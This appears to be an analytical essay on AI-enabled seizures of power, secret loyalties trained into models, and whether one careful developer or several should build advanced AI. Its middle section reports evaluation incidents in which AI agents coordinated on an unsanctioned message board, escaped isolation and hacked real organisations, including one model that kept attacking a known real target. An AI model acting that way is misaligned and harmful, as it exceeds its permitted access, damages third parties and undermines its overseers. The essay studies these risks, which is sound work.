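A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The head of an AI company might train one into a model that the army later uses to control its drones. The model would pass the army's tests and behave normally for years, until the company head gave a signal. If it also helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A few units might be enough for a coup, since small forces have succeeded when the rest of the army did not intervene.

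**Exclusive access.** A small group in a company or government could keep the most capable AI for itself. It might use the AI to plan a takeover and to shut down its opponents' communications during the takeover. The opponents would have no comparable AI to warn or defend them.

Only exclusive access requires a lead. A president could build a loyal AI workforce with the second-best AI, provided it was good enough to replace people. But a lead makes both loyal AI workforces and secret loyalties more dangerous. If the army, the police and the courts all use models from one developer, a single secret loyalty could compromise all of them, and there would be no rival of similar ability to examine those models.

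These scenarios are forecasts. A coup of this kind requires AI that can reliably do the work of soldiers or officials, and institutions that put that AI in charge of weapons or essential services. A country could refuse to do this, but it would be under pressure to follow if its enemies already had. The secret-loyalty case also requires a few insiders to avoid detection by their colleagues and by the customer's tests.

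### Why alignment can make this worse

Unreliable AI is a poor tool for seizing power because it might misunderstand an order, expose the plan or pursue its own aims. Alignment research reduces these risks, so the better a developer is at alignment, the more useful its AI is to anyone who gains control of the company.

A developer can instead align its AI to obey the law and refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. This would restore some of the protection that disobedient officers provide. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, or keep a version that never had it. Anthropic already offers the same underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2 for advanced hacking and biology. There are good reasons for this, but it shows that the developer can decide what a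 model will refuse, and for whom. A ban on helping with coups therefore protects the public only if nobody inside the company can quietly lift it.

One clear benefit of alignment research here is that its methods for discovering whether a model is deceiving its testers could also uncover a secret loyalty, which is a hidden aim. Outsiders can use those methods only if they have enough access to the model and the people being investigated don't control the investigation.

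### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

One company has already decided who could use a strategically important AI model, though nobody has used AI to stage a coup. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security holes. The model had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against a general release because attackers could have used the model too.

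Anthropic instead gave the model to a consortium called Project Glasswing for defensive work. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

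Project Glasswing illustrates the safety case for a lead. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so defenders had limited time to prepare. It added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project, in industries including power, water and healthcare.

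The same measure gave a private company an unusual kind of authority. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) accepts that Anthropic appeared to be acting responsibly, but objects that it was deciding alone which critical infrastructure to defend first. If Anthropic overlooked a hospital's software, patients who had no say in the decision would suffer. Tech Policy Press complains that Anthropic brought in powerful companies that profit from AI development, but no civil society group or labour union. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June about 200 organisations had access.

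Even so, Glasswing falls well short of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. The partners included Google, a direct competitor that could notice if Anthropic was exaggerating or hiding something. Many of the holes they fixed were in widely used software, so people without access benefited too. Anthropic's own staff had the most exclusive access, because they had the model before any partner did. A company planning to misuse such a model would also have that head start, and outsiders might not know that the model existed.

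The US government then showed that it could stop the company from supplying a model, at least in this case. It issued an export control directive suspending all access to the next version, Mythos 5, and to its safeguarded counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved. But a company and a government now shared the power to choose who got access, and an organisation in another country could not vote either of them out. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* criticises both for concentrating control in a few companies, and argues that they neglect policies that would make society more resistant to attack.

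In October, Anthropic opened a three-level access programme that security teams can apply to join, and moved Glasswing's members into it. An application process is fairer than private invitations, but Anthropic still runs the process. The company had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

### Amodei on the power of AI companies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists AI companies, after several kinds of state, among the actors who might use AI to seize power, and admits that this is awkward for the chief executive of an AI company to say. Such companies control large data centres, train the best models and know most about using them. Some also have products that many millions of people use every day, and he suggests that a company could use its products to brainwash people. He thinks companies are less dangerous than states mainly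 because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

He concludes that ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to be enough. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products to spread propaganda for themselves.

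In November, Amodei responded to an Axios report on whether people should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Anyone who accepts that principle has to reject a permanent monopoly for careful developers, however safe it might be. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that he also accepted that recursive self-improvement may need limits, but did not say where they should be.

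These statements are worth taking seriously, because a chief executive gains little by telling the public to distrust companies like his. But they do not bind Anthropic, and his successor might not share his views. A promise about the use of computing power also means little unless outsiders can see how it is used.

### Two objections

Some people think the first priority is to make sure that humans stay in control of AI, and that the question of which humans hold power should come second. They argue that if a misaligned AI escapes human control, neither a company nor a dictator will be in power, and everyone may be dead.

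The risk that a small group uses AI to seize power needs attention alongside alignment, even though losing control to AI could be the worse outcome. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI escapes control and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance that a small group uses it to seize power. The overall chance of a seizure is then 7%. If better alignment cuts the first risk to 5%, the chance of a seizure rises to 9.5%, because AI is more likely to remain under someone's control. The total danger still falls from 37% to 14.5%, so the alignment work is worth doing, but seizures of power now make up about two thirds of the remaining risk. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever alignment improves and nothing else does.

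Laws, courts and inspections take years to establish, and a group that already has overwhelming power has little reason to accept them. Coups and loss of control over AI can also make each other more likely. People plotting a coup would have to hide their AI from auditors, switch off its monitoring and give it control of weapons or computer networks. If that AI were misaligned, it would then have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. So some measures that prevent coups also make it harder for AI to escape control.

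Others accept that control would be concentrated and point to its advantages. A developer with no close rival is under less pressure to skimp on safety. Keeping fewer copies of a dangerous model leaves thieves fewer places to steal it from. Project Glasswing could give defenders a head start only because a single company had the model and could choose whom to tell. If twenty companies had reached that capability in the same week, at least one would probably have released it to everyone.

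These advantages are real, and they make the choice between one project and several difficult. But they come from having few developers, and they don't depend on those developers being unaccountable. Court orders and inspections don't create new competitors, and they don't necessarily create new copies of the weights. Outside control has its own risks, since inspectors can leak secrets and governments can abuse their authority. But without it, the advantages last only as long as the people in charge remain careful, and nobody can replace them if they stop.

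## Who counts as careful, and who decides

Anyone who wants careful developers to stay ahead first has to decide which developers are careful. No independent body certifies AI companies as careful, so the label comes mostly from the companies themselves, which have a great deal to gain from it.

### Why a company can't certify itself

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). Its reputation for safety helps it attract researchers, customers and investors. If governments began to restrict developers they considered careless, that reputation would also protect it from competition. An Anthropic executive who decided that the company wasn't careful enough to build advanced AI would be going against its commercial interests.

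This can distort the answer even if nobody lies. Employees who think their company is reckless tend to leave, so those who remain mostly trust it. Some honest beliefs also suit the company's interests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that making future AI safe will require more powerful AI, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hope their models will work out how to build safer ones. They may be right, but a company that believes this can count almost any gain in capability as progress on safety. Still, Pachocki calls the race towards self-improving AI risky and favours binding rules that might slow every company down.

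A company also chooses which dangers to be careful about. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's AI. Criminals have used Anthropic's model Claude in fraud schemes, and someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data. Anthropic's emphasis makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but a public authority deciding which developers are careful might well prefer Khlaaf's standard.

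Outsiders can't easily correct a company's view of itself, because they see little of its training or its unreleased models and rarely learn how often something goes wrong. Mills (2026) reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, far more than the companies had described in public. Amodei himself writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

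### Founders who distrusted the leader

Several of today's leading AI companies were founded out of distrust of whoever was ahead. In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, then one of the most ambitious AI laboratories. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, they and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, partly so that no single company would control advanced AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first, but OpenAI would decide which projects qualified.

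Some of OpenAI's own staff then lost confidence in it. In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. They disagreed with OpenAI's direction, including how it released and commercialised its models, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded another rival, xAI, in 2023.

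OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a body other than ordinary shareholders the power to overrule managers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's board, even now that the public can buy its shares. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has a veto on safety and security, and state attorneys general require it to focus on those issues. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement therefore mattered little. He was more worried that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to change the terms if this structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. These bodies are more independent than a chief executive, but they are still part of the companies they oversee.

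Whether each new company lowered the risk depends on how its rivals reacted. Suppose two developers are racing, and whichever wins has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. A more careful developer joins, with a one-in-three chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to about 33%. But the newcomer also puts the other two under pressure. If that raises their risk from 40% to 50%, the overall risk returns to 40%, and any further increase leaves it higher than before the newcomer joined.

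These numbers are invented, and nobody can rerun history to find the real ones. There is good evidence that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google to hurry out its own chatbot. Anthropic's effect is harder to judge. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months, which is what Amodei means by a "Race to the Top". He believes the industry is safer than it would be without Anthropic, but he admits that Anthropic's lead also speeds up the field.

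The newcomers did more for the founders' other aim, preventing a monopoly on advanced AI. Google doesn't have one, and it might have come much closer without OpenAI and Anthropic, though those companies also made the race more crowded.

Insiders still disagree about whether the current leaders are careful. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments. Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. Anthropic cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy in response. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, so even people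 with much of the same information and the same fears can disagree about what to do.

### The incidents of 2026

The leaders' record in 2026 offers some evidence that doesn't depend on what they say about themselves. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. METR (2026), in an investigation with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only internally, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

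Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the behaviour behind the attack had first emerged in May.

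Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), identifies six test runs out of 141,006 in which Claude models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its partner in running the tests, had left them connected.

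The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had reached a real company's systems, and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation and published it. The package ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

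Other leading companies had similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists one from August in which Meta's Muse, also during testing by Irregular, got onto the internet through a misconfiguration and hacked another company. In September Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

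Many of these failures had little to do with the hard parts of alignment. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet requires no breakthrough. Reading the logs afterwards takes very little effort, but these companies didn't always do it. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, so the evidence had been in its records for about three months. The company accepts that checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

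However, the incidents don't show that the leaders are more careless than other developers. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A company that never reviewed its runs would have reported none, so a lagging developer's lack of reports doesn't show that it is more careful. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, wrote that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

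The incidents also leave it unclear how far the models were at fault. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Each company was classifying its own case, and Anthropic chose the category that does less damage to its claim to be good at alignment. Anthropic may still be right, because its models had been told something false about where they were.

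### Does talk of safety protect the leaders?

Some critics think the leading companies' warnings serve mainly to keep competitors out. That would be *regulatory capture*, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to protect itself instead of the public. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, compares such capture to makers of new drugs designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. He argues that Amodei's proposals would have this effect because only wealthy companies could afford independent safety tests, and a start-up with ten employees couldn't cope with complex compliance rules.

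Miller is right that a fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one. But legislators can write rules that spare small companies, as California did in SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Miller also says chip export controls are part of Amodei's plan to protect his company, yet he argues that they drove China to build a fiercely competitive chip industry. If he is right about China, the controls are a poor way to protect the company from competition.

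David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. According to Fortune (2026), he believes the company uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that he has also called the companies' request for an antitrust waiver (legal permission for competitors to make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid) a pretext for building a cartel. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks instead that the companies want a waiver because none of them wants to slow down alone while its rivals race ahead. Companies with either motive would make the same request, so we can't infer their motive from the request alone.

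The leading AI companies do face commercial pressure. Von Thun, who warned of a "safety cartel", told Tom's Hardware that they lack "huge moats" and are "definitely vulnerable". Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that these companies called for slower development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them on price, but she also thinks their safety concerns are partly genuine.

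Commercial interest doesn't fully explain what the companies do, though. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). All three companies depend on selling access to closed models, but they made different decisions. Refusing suited Anthropic's business, but it was unpopular with developers and partners whose goodwill the company needed.

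Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, alleges that the company tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with regulation wouldn't normally ask for weaker rules. Both charges could still be true if Anthropic supported rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself and opposed the others, but checking this would require comparing the bills clause by clause.

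A rule can be good for the public even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. The company's motives matter less than whether a competent newcomer could comply with the rule, and whether someone other than the leading companies judges compliance. A licence that any developer can earn by passing a published test protects the leaders much less than one that depends on reputation.

### Power-seeking without bad motives

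Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave a reason for suspicion that doesn't depend on anyone being selfish. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and tries to keep research and model weights private. He noted that safety advocates had helped found three leading AI laboratories.

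Ngo doesn't conclude that these people are power-hungry, or even that their strategies are wrong, since nobody can get anything done without some power. But outsiders can't see their motives. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe and someone who wants to rule may both try to build the best AI first, keep it secret and restrict everyone else. Outsiders therefore often judge a policy by how it shifts power, however good the arguments for it are. Ngo considers this habit useful, because people often invent arguments to justify seeking power.

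That habit will sometimes block a good policy proposed by honest people. But Ngo also warns that people who think it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well tend to try to control everyone who might spoil the plan. Their attempts provoke a backlash, which makes them more worried and leads them to seek more control. This warning applies closely to the strategy of keeping careful developers ahead. Ngo recommends informing the public and creating mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also thinks decision-makers' competence matters more than whether they already worry about AI.

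Anthropic met such a backlash the day before its shares began trading. CAIS led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and rejects its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Its more than 1,000 signatories include campaigners who want to pause AI and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerating it. Some also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The statement makes an accusation about Anthropic's conduct, and the signatories did not test its models.

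### Checks an outsider could apply

A company's conduct is evidence that it is careful only if a careless company would be less likely to do the same. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If careful companies would delay a risky model 80% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time, a delay raises the chance that this company is careful from 50% to 80%. If delays also please investors, careless companies might delay 60% of the time, and the same delay would raise the chance only to 57%.

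With that in mind, an outsider could ask four things about a developer:

1. Has it given up money or position for safety when it had little to gain commercially?
2. Has it kept its commitments after they became inconvenient?
3. Does it look for its own incidents and disclose them before anyone else finds them?
4. Does it give access to people who are likely to criticise it?

Anthropic is a good company to try these on, because it makes the strongest claim to be careful.

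Anthropic has made some real sacrifices. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that the company is still in a legal battle with the White House, which demanded that it remove some restrictions on the Defense Department's use of its models. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in. The dispute also shows how much power Anthropic already has, since it is setting limits on what an elected government can do with its models. The six-week training delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, as WPXI reports. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious sacrifice. A pause can also bring political influence, since the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their companies' voluntary pauses that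 day when they called for tighter rules, according to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

Anthropic does worst on keeping inconvenient commitments because, as competition grew, it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts the company's reasoning, but objects that the old promise could have stopped a release, whereas Anthropic grades itself on the goals that replaced it. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is unfair in this case, since Anthropic published the new policy and explained it to the press. Openness is better than secrecy, but outsiders can't predict much about what a company will do next time from a commitment it can drop when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

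Its record on disclosing incidents is mixed. It looked for break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement, but it stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs and published an account a week later. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so it could probably have kept quiet. Its account also includes unflattering details, such as that one of its models knowingly went on attacking a real company. By comparison, Google disclosed its incidents only after a newspaper asked about them.

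Access for critics is harder to assess. Anthropic has let METR examine internal data and has begun to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company. But Mowshowitz complains that the laboratories haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A short visit is also no substitute for regular access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. The company could redact their report, though they say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, and ideally to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. A harder test would be to admit researchers from an organisation like CAIS, which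 has said that Anthropic isn't safe.

Anthropic has done several things that a purely cynical company probably wouldn't have done. That is a reason to trust it more than a developer that has done none of them, but the broken commitment is a reason not to give it a protected lead based on its promises. The four checks also measure willingness more than skill. A company could pass all four and still be unable to align a model much more capable than today's.

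Someone also has to apply the checks, and every obvious candidate has interests of its own. The White House might call a company careful because it had stopped resisting military demands. Rival developers understand the technology best, but would gain customers if the leader failed the checks. Campaigners who want AI development to stop might never be satisfied. If passing gave a company a protected lead, all of them would have even more reason to influence the result.

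## Weighing the two risks with one developer or several

Even an authority that could reliably identify careful developers would have to decide how many to keep. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this choice as an example of how addressing one AI risk in isolation can make another worse.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine this choice in the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By "western", they mostly mean American. In their sense, a government could *centralise* development by merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one.

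### What changes with a single project

A single western project would have no western competitor to race. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it seems, because teams inside one project can race each other and a government could restrain several projects through regulation. Competition can also push developers to be safer, which people in the field call a *race to the top*. A company might look for faults in a competitor's model, publish safety research to appear more responsible, or build a safer product because customers want one.

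A single US project could either help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead and leave more time for a pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, to slow the United States down. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several. If the United States had set it up to beat China, its leaders might find a pause politically difficult even if the US lead left enough time for one.

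The effect on power is much clearer. Without competitors, a single project would have more resources, and fewer qualified outsiders could expose its misconduct. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably be closer to the government too, because a president has limited time and can work much more closely with one project than with five. That closeness would give the project access to state resources and make the project and the government less able to check each other.

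Hadshar and Davidson expect all this to make a coup easier, since a single project could more easily keep its best AI to itself or build a secret loyalty into it. They also expect less pluralism, because fewer groups would have the means to pursue their own idea of a good future. Rules on access and oversight could limit the damage, but a project without competitors could abandon those rules more easily than a company could stop competing.

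The last effect is on information security, mainly the protection of model weights from theft. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and government help to protect them. But it would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. It might also have more weak points than the companies it replaced. In a reply to a reader, one of the two authors imagines a national project with 1,000 employees replacing three laboratories with 100 each. Overall, the two authors think the weights would be harder to steal but that China would put more effort into stealing them. Centralising is therefore more likely to stop weaker thieves than China.

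### The verdict against centralising

Hadshar and Davidson's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising AI development would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because it would lead to an extreme concentration of power without making AI much less likely to escape human control. They expect China to speed up in response, and think regulation could deal with much of the racing between American companies. They have also seen no convincing plan for stopping a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful.

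They list seven ways this guess could be wrong. For example, the government might be unable to protect several projects from theft, or regulation might do little to slow a race. They also admit that they haven't modelled how the risks trade off against each other, and that they put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people do.

Hadshar and Davidson also consider the possibility that centralisation is inevitable, which would make the debate pointless. They argue that the rising cost of training frontier models leads to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of building it, two projects could each take half and still make a profit. A government that wants to be involved for national security reasons can use contracts and partnerships instead of merging the projects. The most serious route to a single project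 is recursive self-improvement that leaves every rival behind. They think outside oversight, or a duty to sell competitors access to fairly recent models, could make this very unlikely, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

They also think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either is run. A closely supervised monopoly is very different from an unchecked one, and competition also varies with how well it is regulated. That seems right, but the number of developers still matters. Supervising a monopoly and regulating competition both require a competent government, and a government that can't regulate five companies may not be able to control one very powerful project either.

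### More developers, more gambles

Aaron Scher raised the most important objection in the comments on the note's LessWrong version, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned AI systems. Each additional developer adds another draw, and a single bad draw could be catastrophic. If each draw carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, five developers together carry a 23% risk.

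Having several developers adds risk even without a race, because five developers make more attempts to build AGI than one. Racing adds a separate risk by making developers careless, so each attempt is more likely to produce a dangerous system. Scher also thinks a misaligned AI does more harm than an aligned one does good, because killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them. He therefore doubts that a careful company's three-month head start would help much. There could also be far more than five attempts. *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the danger could appear suddenly if individuals gain access to much more computing power and unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI.

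Hadshar replied that having more projects also means more attempts at alignment. She is more worried about a misaligned AI with no equal than about one that has to contend with powerful aligned systems. Davidson went further and argued that one good developer could rescue the rest by sharing a solution to alignment, publishing convincing evidence that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, or showing that safe development can be profitable. Scher estimated the chance that each would meaningfully change the risk if it happened at 75%, 30% and 20% respectively. But he doubted that companies would give their competitors such valuable secrets.

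Davidson thinks that, now and for the next few years, one good developer does much more good than one bad developer does harm. He accepts that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. That is a big concession, because people who want a single project are mostly worried about AI at that level. In a later reply, he said he had become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and probably also better than six. So even an opponent of centralising can want far fewer developers than a free market might produce.

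Scher applies similar reasoning to theft. If hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into a single project, and a 33% chance with each of three projects when they split their effort, they have a 70% chance of getting into at least one of the three. One of the note's authors replies that what matters is whether every project is secure enough, and expects the US government could protect two to five projects at the second-highest of five security levels, and perhaps at the highest.

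Another reader objects that the note compares one project with several on the same date, although the danger depends on how capable their AI is. At the same level of capability, the reader argues, the weights are equally worth stealing, and a single project would protect them better. Hadshar and Davidson answer that China would take the existence of a national project as a sign that the United States considered AGI decisive, and so would try harder to steal the weights even if the AI were no more capable.

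Some readers think a single project would be slower, and that this would be good. One cites nuclear fusion, which had many projects in the 1960s but where progress became very slow after funding was centralised. Others blame the technology of the time for that slowdown. Hadshar and Davidson count a slowdown as a drawback because it shrinks the lead over China. But if Chinese developers slowed down too, as ChinaTalk suggests, a slower American project would lose less of its lead than they fear. A single project is also easier to stop, since fewer people have to agree to a pause.

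These benefits depend on who runs the project. A single project creates fewer chances for disaster than several would, but if its managers are careless, each chance is riskier. One reader gave up on a post weighing the advantages of a US-led project after concluding that President Trump would appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

### Races to the top

If competition made developers more careful, each additional developer would add less risk. One sign that it does is that other developers adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives an economic reason to expect more of this effect. In its model, businesses that build products on AI models have to pay when those models cause problems, so they want safer ones. Competition between these businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. But these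 businesses are a developer's customers, and they could compete with each other even if there were only one developer. The paper's model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

Leaving those out matters because customers only pay for safety they can see. They might leave a company whose model lies about its work. But a model that deceives its developer may behave perfectly in everyday use, so customers would have nothing to complain about until it was too late. Scher became more pessimistic even about faults that customers can see. He noticed that several companies had released models that told blatant lies, and many people, including him, used them anyway because they were more capable.

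Most of the theory also suggests that competition makes developers less careful about the largest risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious rival. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence these work in the long run. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits, yet under some conditions the only stable outcome is that both race forever.

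Races to the top therefore give us reason to expect better published policies and fewer obvious faults, but little reason to expect a lagging developer to pay for expensive alignment work that its customers will never notice.

### An illustration with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two risks trade off. Four developers' AIs have a 2%, 5%, 20% and 20% chance, respectively, of causing a catastrophe. Because the developers check one another, there is only a 3% chance that somebody abuses the power AI gives them. The chance that everything goes well is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.97, or about 58%, so the total risk is about 42%.

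Now suppose only the most careful developer remains. Its AI still has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, but with no rivals to check it, the risk of abuse rises to 15%. The total risk falls to about 17%, so having a single developer is much safer, even though its power is five times as likely to be abused.

Cutting the risk from each of the two laggards from 20% to 5% would also lower the total risk from four developers to about 18.5%, almost as low as the single developer's.

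| Who develops advanced AI | Catastrophe risks | Risk of abuse | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers | 2%, 5%, 20%, 20% | 3% | 42% |
| One careful developer | 2% | 15% | 17% |
| Four developers, laggards made safer | 2%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 3% | 18.5% |
| The two most careful developers | 2%, 5% | 8% | 14% |
| One developer, wrongly thought careful | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| One careful developer and a laggard abroad | 2%, 20% | 15% | 33% |

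The answer therefore depends on whether anyone can make the laggards safer without eliminating them. If nobody can, a single careful developer looks far better than four developers. If laws, inspections or shared safety methods can cut each laggard's risk to about 4%, that advantage disappears.

The single developer's good result depends heavily on favourable assumptions. If the authority chooses the wrong company, or can't stop a laggard in another country, the total nearly doubles. Keeping two careful developers gives the lowest total in the table, in line with Davidson's preference for two over one or six. That result depends on the second developer being able to restrain the first. If the risk of abuse with two developers were above about 10.5%, a single developer would be safer.

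There is some evidence that developers can be made safer while they keep competing, though it consists of people's judgements. In one version of the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses, independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a limit on it. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40% without removing any company. A 40% risk is still terrible, and a government could impose such a limit only on companies within its reach.

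### What the calculation leaves out

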